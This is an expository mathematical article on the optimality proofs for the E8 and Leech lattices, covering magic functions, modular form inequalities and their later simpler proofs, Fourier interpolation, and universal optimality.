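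Shifting z by 1 changes the sign of every half-integer power of q, so ψS = ψI − ψT is exactly twice the part of ψI with half-integer powers. The decay of ψS therefore also rules out q^(−3/2) and q^(−1/2) terms in ψI. These terms would create poles, as q^(−1/2) would have in dimension 8.

For r > 2, the eigenfunction with eigenvalue −1 is

b24(r) = −4i sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ ψI(it) e^(−πr²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

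Its extension to all r vanishes at 0, √2 and 2, with slope 928√2πi at √2 and −8πi at 2.

### The magic function and its special values

As in dimension 8, the value 1 at the origin and the double root of ĝ24 at the shortest lattice length, now 2, determine the two coefficients:

g24 = −(πi/113218560) a24 − (i/(262080π)) b24.

The transform ĝ24 is the same expression with a plus sign in front of the b24 term. Cohn and colleagues read off the following values from the expansions:

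| | g24 | ĝ24 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coefficient of r² at 0 | −14347/5460 | −205/156 |
| Value at √2 | 1/156 | 1/156 |
| Slope at √2 | −146√2/4095 | −5√2/117 |
| Slope at 2 | −1/16380 | 0 |

The coefficients of r² in g24 and ĝ24 are the fractions that Cohn and Miller conjectured. The a24 term contributes −3587/1820 to both coefficients, and the b24 term contributes −1793/2730 to the coefficient in g24 and 1793/2730 to the one in ĝ24.

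Poisson summation explains why g24 and ĝ24 agree at √2. Each of the other 23 even unimodular lattices in dimension 24 has some number N of vectors of length √2. Since both functions vanish at all the longer vectors, the identity for such a lattice reduces to

g24(0) + N g24(√2) = ĝ24(0) + N ĝ24(√2).

The values at 0 are equal, so the values at √2 are too. The function g24 is positive at √2, which the linear programming bound allows because it restricts the sign of g24 only from 2 onwards.

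### Two familiar inequalities

For r > 2, substituting the sine formulas into g24 gives

g24(r) = sin²(πr²/2) × ∫ A(t) e^(−πr²t) dt,

A(t) = (π/28304640) t¹⁰φ(i/t) − (1/(65520π)) ψI(it).

The formula for ĝ24 has B(t) in place of A(t), with a plus sign before the last term. As in dimension 8, we want A to be negative and B positive for all t > 0. Since ψI(it) = −t¹⁰ψS(i/t), replacing t by 1/t turns these conditions into

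φ(it) + (432/π²) ψS(it) < 0 and φ(it) − (432/π²) ψS(it) > 0.

As before, the formula for ψS shows that ψS(it) is negative, so the inequality for A follows if φ(it) is negative too. In dimension 8 the corresponding sign was obvious because the numerator of φ0 is a square. The numerator of φ is not a square, so its sign requires a proof, even though its first coefficients are all negative.

### The gap below √2

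The formula for ĝ24 has to cover smaller distances as well, because ĝ24 must be nonnegative everywhere. In B the terms in e^(4πt) cancel, which extends the formula from r > 2 to r > √2. In dimension 8 the corresponding cancellation removed all exponential growth, and the formula held for every r > 0. Here some growth remains:

B(t) = (1/39) t e^(2πt) − (10/(117π)) e^(2πt) + terms that grow no faster than t.

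For r below √2 the integral diverges, so B > 0 no longer tells us the sign of ĝ24.

No other choice of coefficients would make the integral converge for all r > 0. If it did, ĝ24 would vanish at √2 because the sine factor does, but ĝ24(√2) = 1/156. This value comes from the leading term of B, whose Laplace transform is 1/(39π²(r² − 2)²). The sine factor is about π²(r² − 2)²/4 near √2, so the product tends to 1/156 as r approaches √2.

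Cohn and colleagues deal with the growth by subtracting its two terms from B for t ≥ 1 and integrating them separately. For r > √2 the separate integral is

e^(−π(r² − 2)) × [(10 − 3π)(2 − r²) + 3] / (117π²(r² − 2)²).

This expression also makes sense for r < √2, where it gives the correct analytic continuation. It is positive there because 3π is slightly less than 10. What remains is

∫ B(t) e^(−πr²t) dt from 0 to 1, plus

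∫ (B(t) − (1/39) t e^(2πt) + (10/(117π)) e^(2πt)) e^(−πr²t) dt from 1 to infinity,

and both integrals converge for every r > 0. The integral from 0 to 1 is positive because B is. To show that ĝ24 is nonnegative below √2, it is therefore enough to prove a third inequality,

B(t) > (1/39) t e^(2πt) − (10/(117π)) e^(2πt) for t ≥ 1.

For t ≤ 10/(3π) ≈ 1.06, the right side is zero or negative, so the inequality follows from B > 0. For larger t, it is stronger than B > 0. *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* describes the inequality as much more complicated than the other two because it mixes modular forms with polynomial and exponential terms.

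### The computer check

Viazovska had used interval arithmetic to prove the inequalities in dimension 8. For dimension 24, the group reduced each inequality to a statement about a polynomial with rational coefficients, which a computer can check exactly. Cohn told de Laat and Vallentin that proving the inequalities was not a big obstacle with either method, because they hold with a little room to spare and do not require delicate estimates.

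The check that φ(it) < 0 for t ≥ 1 goes as follows:

- Multiply φ by Δ², which is positive on the imaginary axis and so does not affect the sign. The coefficients of the numerator grow only like a power of n. Simple bounds for E2, E4 and E6 show that the coefficient of qⁿ is at most 513200655360(n + 1)²⁰ in absolute value.
- Keep the terms up to q⁴⁹. For t ≥ 1 we have q < 1/535, and the terms from q⁵⁰ onwards add up to less than 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶ in absolute value.
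- Add 10⁻⁵⁰q⁶ to the shortened series, which gives a polynomial at least as large as the true function. Sturm's theorem, applied in exact rational arithmetic, shows that it has no sign change between 0 and 1/535.
- Look at very small q, where the leading term −3657830400q³ makes the polynomial negative. It is therefore negative throughout the interval, and so is φ(it).

For t ≤ 1, the proof again uses the transformation rule to replace t by 1/t. The inequality becomes

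−t²φ(it) + itφ₁(it) + φ₂(it) > 0 for t ≥ 1,

which contains factors of t and π as well as powers of q. Cohn and colleagues replace π by ten-digit fractions, rounded up or down so that each replacement can only make the left side smaller. They treat t in the same way, using the bounds 1 ≤ t ≤ 1/(23q^(1/2)). The upper bound holds because t e^(−πt) is at most e^(−π), which is less than 1/23. The result is a polynomial in q^(1/2), and Sturm's theorem shows that it has no sign change between 0 and 1/23.

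The same method, with the same cut at q⁵⁰ and error bound, proves that B is positive and that the third inequality holds. The authors published their code for PARI/GP, a free computer algebra system, and wrote that any such system could easily repeat the calculations. They chose straightforward proofs and did not try to optimise them.

### Optimality and uniqueness

With these inequalities, g24 satisfies the conditions of the linear programming bound with r = 2. No packing in dimension 24 can have density greater than vol B(1), which is the density of the Leech lattice, so

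Δ₂₄ = π¹²/12! ≈ 0.0019296.

This closes the tiny gap that Cohn and Kumar had left for general packings.

Since A(t) is negative, g24 has no unwanted roots beyond 2, and the uniqueness argument of Cohn and Elkies applies. The Leech lattice is therefore the only periodic packing with this density, up to scaling, rigid motions and reflection. Reflection is needed because, as Cohn points out, the Leech lattice has left-handed and right-handed versions that no rotation can turn into each other. E8 does not, since its symmetries include reflections.

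## Simpler proofs of the inequalities, 2023 to 2026

The 2016 proofs used a computer to check the sign conditions on the modular forms. Cohn and colleagues remarked that inequalities of this kind are "clearly provable if true", because the two sides are never equal and their behaviour for very large t is easy to work out, so a finite calculation can cover the rest. But Romik found the original check complicated and lacking in conceptual insight, and in 2023 gave a proof for dimension 8 that a person can verify. In 2024, Seewoo Lee gave a different proof that also covers dimension 24.

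### The two inequalities in dimension 8

After replacing t by 1/t, the conditions A(t) < 0 and B(t) > 0 become

φ0(it) − (36/π²) ψS(it) > 0 and φ0(it) + (36/π²) ψS(it) < 0, for every t > 0.

At t = 1, for example, φ0 is about 1082 and (36/π²)ψS is about −2011, so the two expressions are about 3093 and −928. (The introduction to *Algebraic proof of modular form inequalities for optimal sphere packings* prints the second inequality with > instead of <, but the proof that follows has the right sign.)

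The first inequality is immediate, because φ0(it) is positive and ψS(it) is negative, as the proof in dimension 8 already showed.

The second inequality is harder because it compares two positive quantities, φ0 and −(36/π²)ψS. They have different weights, and the constant 36/π² looks out of place beside two functions with rational coefficients. Multiplying by Δ removes the denominators. In dimension 8, let

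F = Δφ0 = (E2E4 − E6)²,

G = −2ΔψS = θ10¹² (2θ10⁸ + 5θ10⁴θ01⁴ + 5θ01⁸).

These are forms of weight 12 and 10, and the hard inequality says that F(it) < (18/π²) G(it) for every t > 0.

### Romik's direct proof

Romik compares the two sides at t = 1, where exact values are available, and uses monotonicity to cover all other t. The rule for S, which already gave E2(i) = 3/π, also gives E6(i) = −E6(i), so E6(i) = 0. The other values involve the gamma function at 1/4, which is about 3.6256:

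E4(i) = 3Γ(1/4)⁸/(64π⁶) and θ10(i) = θ01(i) = Γ(1/4)/(2π)^(3/4).

For t ≥ 1, we write the inequality as (π²/18)F < G and expand both sides:

(π²/18) F(it) = 28800π² e^(−4πt) + 1036800π² e^(−6πt) + …,

G(it) = 20480 e^(−3πt) + 2015232 e^(−5πt) + ….

None of the coefficients is negative. For F this follows from the identity E2E4 − E6 = 720 Σ nσ3(n)qⁿ. For G, Romik shows that the series is twice the odd part, in powers of e^(πiz), of θ10⁸θ00¹² + θ10¹²θ00⁸, whose coefficients are all nonnegative. Multiplying both sides by e^(3πt) makes the left side a sum of decreasing exponentials, so for t ≥ 1 it is at most its value at t = 1, about 13,130. The right side is always at least 20,480.

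For t ≤ 1, Romik replaces t by 1/t and applies the transformation rules. After division by t¹⁰, the two sides become

P(t) = 2E4² − (2π/3) t E4(E2E4 − E6) + (π²/18) t² (E2E4 − E6)²,

Q(t) = θ01¹² (2θ01⁸ + 5θ01⁴θ10⁴ + 5θ10⁸),

with all the forms evaluated at it. We need P(t) < Q(t) for t ≥ 1. This is more delicate, because both functions tend to 2:

P(t) = 2 + (960 − 480πt) e^(−2πt) + …,

Q(t) = 2 + 240 e^(−2πt) − 10240 e^(−3πt) + ….

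Romik subtracts the common 2 and magnifies what is left, proving that for t ≥ 1

(2 − Q(t)) e^(2πt) ≤ 288 and (2 − P(t)) e^(2πt) ≥ 468.

The signs in the series for Q alternate, which Slipper had already proved using the theta series of a 20-dimensional lattice. Romik's own argument is shorter. Shifting z by 1 removes the alternation, and the shifted function equals

(6X⁵ + 15X⁴Y + 10X³Y² + Y⁵)/16, with X = θ10⁴ and Y = θ00⁴ + θ01⁴.

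X and Y have nonnegative coefficients, so (2 − Q)e^(2πt) is at most the constant −240 plus its positive terms. Those terms decrease with t and add up to about 527.02 at t = 1, which gives an upper bound of about 287.02 for t ≥ 1.

To bound P, Romik splits (2 − P)e^(2πt) into three parts. Two of them increase for t ≥ 1, and the third, built from E4(E2E4 − E6), is never negative. The first two add up to about 468.39 at t = 1, so the whole expression is at least that large for t ≥ 1. The proof needs no computer, but the three parts are tailored to these particular functions.

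### Lee's proof by a monotone quotient

Lee explains the constant 18/π² as the limit of the quotient F(it)/G(it) as t tends to 0. The quotient decreases as t increases, so it stays below 18/π² for every t > 0, which is the hard inequality.

The limit follows from the formulas for P and Q. As t grows, E4 and θ01 tend to 1, while E2E4 − E6 and θ10 decay exponentially, even after multiplication by powers of t. Hence

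F(i/t)/G(i/t) = (18/π²) P(t)/Q(t) → (18/π²) × 2/2 = 18/π².

To show that the quotient decreases, let D = q d/dq as before. On the imaginary axis, differentiating with respect to t is the same as applying −2πD, so

d/dt (F/G) = −2π (DF·G − F·DG)/G².

It is enough to prove that L = DF·G − F·DG is positive. Both terms in L have weight 24, and π and t no longer appear.

Lee works with the Serre derivative, written ∂ₖF = DF − (k/12)E2F. In terms of it, Ramanujan's identities become

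∂₁E2 = −E4/12, ∂₄E4 = −E6/3, ∂₆E6 = −E4²/2.

There is also a product rule, ∂ₖ₊ₘ(UV) = (∂ₖU)V + U(∂ₘV). In L we can replace D by ∂₁₀ in both terms, since the extra multiples of E2FG cancel. Applying ∂₂₂ to L then cancels the products of first derivatives and leaves

∂₂₂L = (∂₁₂∂₁₀F) G − F (∂₁₂∂₁₀G).

The second derivatives can be found by hand. Write u = E2E4 − E6 and v = E4² − E2E6, so that F = u². Ramanujan's identities give

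∂₅u = (5/12) v and ∂₇v = (7/12) E4 u.

By the product rule, ∂₁₀F = (5/6)uv, and differentiating again gives

∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (25/72) v² + (35/72) E4 u² = (5/6) E4F + (25/72)(v² − E4u²).

Expanding the last bracket makes the mixed terms cancel:

v² − E4u² = (E4³ − E6²)(E4 − E2²) = 1728Δ (E4 − E2²).

By Ramanujan's formula for DE2, the factor E4 − E2² equals 288 Σ nσ1(n)qⁿ. Calling that sum U, we get

∂₁₂∂₁₀F = (5/6) E4F + 172800 ΔU.

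The corresponding calculation with theta functions gives

∂₁₂∂₁₀G = (5/6) E4G − 640 Δθ10⁴.

When we substitute these into ∂₂₂L, the terms with E4 cancel:

∂₂₂L = Δ (172800 UG + 640 θ10⁴F).

Every factor on the right is positive on the imaginary axis, so ∂₂₂L is positive there.

It remains to go back from the Serre derivative to L itself. Since DΔ = E2Δ,

d/dt [ L(it)/Δ(it)^(22/12) ] = −2π ∂₂₂L(it)/Δ(it)^(22/12) < 0.

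The function in brackets decreases, so if L is positive for all large t, it is positive for every t. For large t, F is approximately a constant multiple of q² and G of q^(3/2), so DF/F tends to 2 and DG/G to 3/2. L is therefore close to (2 − 3/2)FG, which is positive, and this completes the proof.

Lee also gives a second proof that L is positive, by factoring it:

L = (15/2) θ10¹² θ00⁸ θ01⁸ (E2E4 − E6) (E4 − ½E2(θ00⁴ + θ01⁴)).

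Only the last factor has an unclear sign, and it equals

¾θ10⁸ + ¼(θ00⁴ + θ01⁴)(θ00⁴ + θ01⁴ − 2E2).

The series for θ00⁴ + θ01⁴ − 2E2 has no negative coefficients, so this is positive too.

### Positive quasimodular forms

The step from a Serre derivative back to the function is part of a more general theory. Lee calls a quasimodular form positive if its values on the imaginary axis are positive, and completely positive if none of its coefficients is negative. Every nonzero completely positive form is positive, but the converse is false. For example, Δ is positive by its product formula, even though its coefficient of q² is −24.

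Differentiation multiplies the coefficient of qⁿ by n, so it preserves complete positivity, but it does not always preserve positivity, since DΔ = E2Δ and E2(it) is negative for small t. It is more useful to infer the positivity of a form from that of its derivative. If a Serre derivative of a form is positive, and the form is positive for large t, then the form is positive for all t > 0.

This rule settles the easier inequality in dimension 24, where the numerator of φ is not a square. There, let F = −Δ²φ and G = −Δ²ψS. The formula for ψS makes G positive. For F, Lee proves

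∂₁₄F = 6706022400 X(6,1) X(12,1),

where X(w,s) is the extremal quasimodular form of weight w and depth s. This is the form that vanishes to the highest possible order at infinity, scaled so that its first nonzero coefficient is 1. The two needed here begin

X(6,1) = q + 18q² + 84q³ + … and X(12,1) = q² + 56q³ + 1002q⁴ + ….

Kaneko and Koike had conjectured that such forms have positive coefficients when the depth is at most 4. Lee proved the conjecture for depth 1 with a recurrence that writes the derivative of each form in terms of forms of lower weight, such as DX(12,1) = 2X(6,1)X(8,1). The first term of F is 3657830400q³, so F is positive for large t and therefore for all t.

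### The harder inequalities in dimension 24

The quotient argument then works almost unchanged. With L = DF·G − F·DG in each dimension, the main differences are as follows:

| | Dimension 8 | Dimension 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of F and G | 12 and 10 | 16 and 14 |
| First powers of q in F and G | q² and q^(3/2) | q³ and q^(5/2) |
| Limit of F/G as t → 0 | 18/π² | 432/π² |
| Serre derivative of L | Δ(172800 UG + 640 θ10⁴F) | 5486745600 Δ X(8,2) G |

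In dimension 24, the second Serre derivative of G is (14/9)E4G, so the last row has only one term. The form X(8,2) is completely positive because its derivative is 2X(4,2)X(6,1), where X(4,2) is the series U from the proof in dimension 8.

The third inequality, which keeps ĝ24 nonnegative below √2, mixes these forms with t and e^(2πt). Where its right side is positive, Lee replaces e^(2πt) by 1/Δ(it), which is larger by the product formula, and then replaces t by 1/t. The claim becomes

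432/π² − F/G > 725760 (Δ/G) (1/(πt³) − 10/(3π²t²)) for 0 < t < 3π/10.

The difference between the two sides tends to 0 as t tends to 0, and Lee proves that it increases throughout this range. Taking more Serre derivatives reduces the proof to showing that E2E4 − E6/10 − 9E4/10 is positive for t ≥ 1. At t = 1 this expression equals (3/π − 9/10)E4(i), which is positive because π < 10/3. Lee proves this bound without a decimal value for π by drawing a regular octagon around the unit circle. The octagon's area, 8(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.314, is greater than π and less than 10/3.

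All the identities in these proofs can be checked by expanding polynomials in E2, E4 and E6, or in E2, θ10⁴ and θ01⁴. Lee supplies computer algebra code and pen-and-paper derivations. Lee's proof needs more algebra than Romik's but depends far less on numerical estimates.

### Inequalities with powers of t

That third inequality still required special treatment because of the powers of t. In February 2026, *Inequalities involving polynomials and quasimodular forms* gave a more general method based on functions of the form tᵐF(it). Differentiating shows that such a function decreases exactly when

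F(it) < (2πt/m) DF(it) for every t > 0,

so proving that tᵐF(it) decreases also proves an inequality that mixes t with quasimodular forms.

Lee proves that three conditions are enough:

- F and DF are positive,
- F(it)/(t DF(it)) tends to 2π/m as t tends to 0, and
- (m + 1)(DF)² − mF·D²F is positive.

By the second condition, the graph of F/DF starts at the origin with slope 2π/m. By the third, its slope stays below that value, so the graph stays under the line 2πt/m.

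For F = X(6,1) and m = 5, the expression in the third condition is ΔX(4,2), so t⁵X(6,1)(it) decreases. For X(12,1) and m = 11, it is a positive multiple of Δ times the form F from the Leech lattice proof. Lee had proved the required positivity in 2024, so t¹¹X(12,1)(it) also decreases. This is equivalent to one of the inequalities in the later proof of universal optimality. Three other inequalities from that proof still have no comparably simple proof.

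The function t⁷X(8,1)(it) is not decreasing, because it has a local maximum at t = 1, and t⁹X(10,1)(it) is not decreasing either. Lee conjectures that tʷ⁻¹X(w,1)(it) decreases for every even weight w ≥ 6 except 8 and 10. Lee also proves that the function decreases when the exponent w − 1 is replaced by the smaller exponent w − ⌈w/6⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and AxiomProver found a proof of one of the starting cases, that t⁸X(10,1)(it) decreases.

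Monotonicity also produces new positive forms. If tᵐF(it) decreases, then it is larger at t than at Nt for any whole number N > 1, so F(z) − NᵐF(Nz) is positive. For X(4,2), with m = 3 and N = 2, this gives

Σ n(σ1(n) − 4σ1(n/2)) qⁿ,

where the second term is absent for odd n. Every even coefficient is negative, yet the sum is positive on the whole imaginary axis. Lee uses forms like this to reprove that the quotient F/G decreases in dimension 24. After removing factors that are plainly positive, L becomes a sum of six positive terms.

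### Positivity for a whole family of dimensions

The numerators of φ0 and φ belong to the family that Feigenbaum, Grabner and Hardin built for dimensions divisible by 4. In August 2026, *Positive quasimodular forms and the sign uncertainty principle* proved that every quasimodular form in this family and every extremal form of depth 2 is positive. The companion functions, which generalise G and may contain a logarithm of theta functions, are positive too.

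The proof splits the imaginary axis at t = 1, where E6 changes sign. For t > 1, E6 is positive, and a formula due to Nakaya writes the extremal forms as power series in 1728/j with positive coefficients, multiplied by positive factors. For t ≤ 1, Lee uses a recurrence in which each new form is a positive multiple of

E4 X(w−2,2) − E6 X(w−4,2).

Here E6 is zero or negative, so neither term can be negative if the earlier forms are positive. A Serre derivative then covers the remaining weights. Similar identities extend the result to the family of Feigenbaum and colleagues. Lee developed three of the supporting results with help from ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. Positivity on the axis is weaker than Kaneko and Koike's conjecture, which remains open in depth 2 for finitely many coefficients of each form.

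In dimensions 8 and 24, this theorem gives another proof of the easier inequality. It does not give the harder one, which requires comparing the two kinds of form. Its main application is to the problem that Cohn and Gonçalves solved in dimension 12: how close to the origin can the last sign change be, if a nonzero function equals its own Fourier transform, vanishes at the origin and is eventually nonnegative? For every dimension d divisible by 4, Lee proves that the smallest possible distance is at most

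√(2⌊d/16⌋ + 2).

In dimension 12 this bound is √2, which is the exact answer. In every other case the inequality is strict. From dimension 52 onwards the bound improves on the best previous explicit one, √((d + 2)/(2π)). For large d the new bound is about 0.354√d, compared with 0.399√d for the old one. An internal OpenAI model has proved that the true distance divided by √d tends to 1/π ≈ 0.318, but that proof gives no explicit bound for any particular dimension.

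## Fourier interpolation, universal optimality and the Fields Medal, 2017 to 2022

The roots that a magic function must have in dimension 8 or 24 determine it completely. As part of her strategy for dimension 8, Viazovska had conjectured the stronger statement that the values and slopes of any radial Schwartz function and its Fourier transform at the lengths √(2n) determine the function. In 2019 she and her four co-authors from the Leech lattice proof proved this conjecture. They used it to show that E8 and the Leech lattice minimise energy for a wide range of repulsive forces, which is a stronger property than being the densest packing.

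### A formula on the line

Interpolation reconstructs a function from its values at selected points. In the classical Whittaker–Shannon formula, the Fourier transform of f vanishes outside an interval of length w, and the values of f at the multiples of 1/w determine f. Most Schwartz functions do not have such a transform. Radchenko and Viazovska (2017), in *Fourier interpolation on the real line*, dropped this condition by sampling f̂ as well as f. For every even Schwartz function f on the line,

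f(x) = Σ f(√n) aₙ(x) + Σ f̂(√n) âₙ(x), over n = 0, 1, 2, …,

where the aₙ are fixed functions that do not depend on f. (They are unrelated to the eigenfunction a used for E8.) Radchenko and Viazovska built them from weakly holomorphic forms for the group generated by z → z + 2 and z → −1/z.

As *From sphere packing to Fourier interpolation* (2024) explains, the aₙ are not quite unique, because Poisson summation over the integers already relates the samples to each other. Requiring â₀ = a₀ removes the ambiguity. At x = 0 the formula then becomes

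f(0) = ½(f(0) + f̂(0)) + Σ (f̂(k) − f(k)), over k = 1, 2, 3, …,

which is Poisson summation rearranged. At other points x it is new.

### The theorem in dimensions 8 and 24

A magic function has double roots, so the corresponding formula for sphere packing has to include slopes. Cohn, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Universal optimality of the E8 and Leech lattices and interpolation formulas*, proved that every radial Schwartz function f in dimension 8 or 24 satisfies

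f(x) = Σ f(√(2n)) aₙ(x) + Σ f′(√(2n)) bₙ(x) + Σ f̂(√(2n)) âₙ(x) + Σ f̂′(√(2n)) b̂ₙ(x).

The sums start at n = 1 in dimension 8 and at n = 2 in dimension 24, so the sample points are exactly the lengths of the nonzero lattice vectors. The aₙ and bₙ are again fixed radial Schwartz functions, different in each dimension.

At x = 0 we can work out the formula by hand. Poisson summation over the lattice gives one equation for f(0) and f̂(0), and differentiating the version for a stretched copy of f gives another. Solving them in dimension d yields

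f(0) = −Σ f(x) − (1/d) × [ Σ |x| f′(x) + Σ |y| f̂′(y) ],

with all sums over the nonzero lattice vectors. In dimension 8 there are 240 vectors of length √2, so the coefficient of f′(√2) is −240√2/8 = −30√2. This must be b₁(0).

The samples can also be chosen freely, as long as they decay faster than every inverse power of n. Any four such sequences are the values and slopes of exactly one radial Schwartz function and its Fourier transform. In particular, bₙ has slope 1 at √(2n), and every other sample of bₙ and b̂ₙ is zero.

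For the magic function g, every sample is zero except the slope at √2, so only one term of the interpolation formula survives:

g = g′(√2) b₁ = −b₁/(30√2).

The value b₁(0) = −30√2 makes g(0) = 1. In dimension 24, g24 = −b₂/16380, so that g24(0) = 1 as well. For any radial Schwartz function that gives the sharp bound, the same samples must be zero, so the function must be a multiple of the same basis function, and its value at the origin fixes the multiple. The magic functions are therefore unique among radial Schwartz functions.

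This fails on the line, where there are at least two magic functions. Cohn and colleagues prove that the values and slopes of f and f̂ at the positive integers do not determine an even Schwartz function f. The integers are too sparse, with only N up to distance N, compared with about N²/2 of the lengths √(2n).

### Generating functions and kernels

The proof starts by testing the formula on complex Gaussians e^(πiτ|x|²), with τ in the upper half-plane. Combinations of these approximate every radial Schwartz function, so it is enough to prove the formula for them. At √(2n) such a Gaussian has value e^(2πinτ) and slope 2πiτ√(2n) e^(2πinτ). The first two sums in the formula therefore become

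F(τ, x) = Σ aₙ(x) e^(2πinτ) + 2πiτ Σ √(2n) bₙ(x) e^(2πinτ).

This is a generating function, a single function whose expansion contains the whole basis. Let F̂ be its Fourier transform in x. The transform of the Gaussian is τ^(−d/2) times the Gaussian for −1/τ, so the interpolation formula turns into

F(τ, x) + τ^(−d/2) F̂(−1/τ, x) = e^(πiτ|x|²).

The factor τ in front of the second sum spoils the periodicity of F, but only mildly. Second differences remove it:

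F(τ + 2, x) − 2F(τ + 1, x) + F(τ, x) = 0,

and the same holds for F̂. Conversely, any solution of these equations with suitable growth gives an interpolation formula. The difference F(τ + 1, x) − F(τ, x) has period 1, and its coefficients give the bₙ. Subtracting τ times this difference from F leaves another function of period 1, whose coefficients give the aₙ.

So the problem is to solve three functional equations. Together they relate the values of F at all the images of a point τ under the modular group to its values at just six of them. To find a solution, Cohn and colleagues extend the sine formula from the packing proofs by adding a second variable:

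F(τ, x) = e^(πiτ|x|²) + 4 sin²(π|x|²/2) × ∫ K(τ, it) e^(−π|x|²t) dt, with t from 0 to infinity.

The formula holds at first for τ in a region around the imaginary axis and for large |x|, and analytic continuation extends it to the rest. The function K is called the kernel. Its second differences in τ are zero, but those of the Gaussian are not. They equal

−4 sin²(π|x|²/2) e^(πi|x|²(τ+1)).

A pole of K supplies the term needed to cancel this. As a function of z, K(τ, z) has a pole at z = τ − 1. When τ crosses the vertical line through 1, the pole crosses the imaginary axis, which is the path of integration, and its residue contributes that term.

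The kernel is an explicit sum of products of a function of τ and a function of z, with Δ(z) and j(τ) − j(z) in the denominator. The factor j(τ) − j(z) puts the poles where τ and z are images of each other under the modular group. Most of the ingredients, namely E2, E4, E6 and the fourth powers of the theta functions, were already used in the packing proofs, but Cohn and colleagues also needed the logarithm of θ10⁴/θ00⁴. The required equations, poles and growth determine the kernel uniquely in each dimension. Its expansion in τ gives integral formulas for all the basis functions, with the formulas for g and g24 as special cases.

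Mathematicians have since found interpolation formulas with different sample points. *Perturbed interpolation formulae and applications* (2020) describes one by Bondarenko, Radchenko and Seip that samples f at points given by the zeros of an L-function, a function of the same kind as the Riemann zeta function, and f̂ at the points (log n)/(4π). *Fourier interpolation from spheres* (2020) extends the formula on the line to higher dimensions and to functions that need not be radial. *Fourier interpolation in dimensions 3 and 4 and real-variable Kloosterman sums* (2025) states that, for radial functions sampled at √n in dimension d, the linear relations among the samples correspond to certain modular forms of weight d/2. On the line, the relation is Poisson summation, which corresponds to the form θ00.

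### Energy and universal optimality

Suppose particles repel each other, and two particles at distance r contribute p(r) to the energy. In a lattice every particle has the same surroundings, so the energy per particle is the sum of p(|x|) over the nonzero lattice vectors. For other configurations, we average the energy per particle over larger and larger balls. We fix the density at one particle per unit volume, since otherwise the particles could keep lowering their energy by spreading out.

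The arrangement with the least energy usually depends on p. In three dimensions, for the Gaussian e^(−πr²), the face-centred cubic lattice seems to have the least energy of any lattice at low density, and the body-centred cubic lattice at high density. The two have equal energy at density 1, where a mixture of large regions of each has about 0.0004% less energy than either.

A configuration is universally optimal if it has the least energy among all configurations of its density for every completely monotonic function of squared distance. This means that p(r) = m(r²), where m is nonnegative and its successive derivatives alternate in sign: m′ ≤ 0, m″ ≥ 0 and so on. Inverse powers 1/rˢ qualify, and so do the Gaussians e^(−αr²) with α > 0. By Bernstein's theorem, every such p is a sum or integral of Gaussians with nonnegative weights, apart from a possible constant, which would make the energy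 infinite for every configuration of density 1. For instance,

1/rˢ = (1/Γ(s/2)) × ∫ α^(s/2 − 1) e^(−αr²) dα, with α from 0 to infinity.

A lattice that minimises the energy for every Gaussian is therefore universally optimal.

Cohn and Kumar had conjectured in 2007 that E8 and the Leech lattice have this property, and had adapted the linear programming bound to energy. Suppose that f is a Schwartz function with f(x) ≤ p(|x|) for all x ≠ 0 and f̂(y) ≥ 0 for all y. Then every configuration of density 1 has energy at least f̂(0) − f(0). For a lattice of covolume 1, the proof takes one line:

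Σ p(|x|) ≥ Σ f(x) = Σ f̂(y) − f(0) ≥ f̂(0) − f(0),

where the first two sums leave out x = 0 and the third runs over the whole dual lattice.

For E8 or the Leech lattice, equality requires f to equal p at every nonzero lattice length and f̂ to vanish there. Since f may not cross p and f̂ may not become negative, the slopes have to match as well. These conditions specify all four sets of samples in the interpolation theorem, so there is only one candidate among radial Schwartz functions:

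f(x) = Σ p(√(2n)) aₙ(x) + Σ p′(√(2n)) bₙ(x).

For the Gaussian p(r) = e^(−αr²), this is F(iα/π, x), the generating function at one point of the imaginary axis. If it satisfies the two inequalities, the lattice has the least possible energy. When α = π, for example, the energy of E8 is E4(i) − 1 ≈ 0.456. The points with integer coordinates have the same density but more than twice the energy, about 0.941.

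### The positivity of the kernel

The inequalities f ≤ p and f̂ ≥ 0 look like separate problems, but the functional equation reduces them to one. By definition f̂(x) = F̂(iα/π, x), and the equation gives

e^(−α|x|²) − f(x) = (π/α)^(d/2) F̂(iπ/α, x).

Both inequalities therefore follow if F̂(τ, x) ≥ 0 for every τ on the imaginary axis. Like F, the function F̂ is a squared sine times an integral, but without the extra Gaussian:

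F̂(τ, x) = 4 sin²(π|x|²/2) × ∫ M(τ, it) e^(−π|x|²t) dt, where M(τ, z) = −τ^(−d/2) K(−1/τ, z).

In dimension 8, it is enough to prove that M(τ, it) > 0 for all τ on the imaginary axis and all t > 0. In dimension 24, the integral diverges when |x| ≤ √2, as it did for ĝ24. Cohn and colleagues again subtract the growing terms, this time from t = 1.01 onwards, and this step requires further inequalities.

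Proving that M is positive took by far the most computation. The inequalities for g and g24 involve one variable and are difficult only at isolated points, whereas this one involves two variables and is difficult along curves. Cohn and colleagues use λ = θ10⁴/θ00⁴, which falls from 1 to 0 along the imaginary axis, to replace τ and z = it with coordinates in the unit square. The kernel then becomes an expression in logarithms and elliptic integrals. Its denominator vanishes on both diagonals of the square, where τ = z or τ = −1/z, so the formula gives 0/0 there even though the kernel is finite. The logarithms cause further difficulties along the edges, and three of the difficult curves meet at each corner.

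Away from these curves, Cohn and his coauthors used interval arithmetic to bound the kernel. Near the diagonals they replaced the quotient with a Taylor expansion with a rigorous error bound, and near the edges and corners they treated the powers of the logarithms separately. They said they had no conceptual proof of the positivity. The proof of the theorem therefore depends on a computer calculation, though the construction of the interpolation basis does not.

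This inequality completes the proof for Gaussians, and averaging the Gaussian bounds extends it to every completely monotonic function of squared distance. The minimizer is also unique among periodic configurations whenever its energy is finite. Nobody had previously proved universal optimality for any configuration in more than one dimension.

### Why least energy implies densest packing

The universal optimality of E8 implies that no periodic packing in dimension 8 is denser, because the energy under e^(−αr²) depends mainly on the shortest distance between centres when α is large. If a denser periodic packing existed, then, scaled to one centre per unit volume, it would have a shortest distance m greater than √2. For large α, its energy would be at most a constant times e^(−αm²), while E8 has energy at least 240e^(−2α). Since m² > 2, the denser packing would have lower energy than E8 for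 large enough α, which contradicts universal optimality. The same argument works for the Leech lattice, with 196,560e^(−4α) in place of 240e^(−2α).

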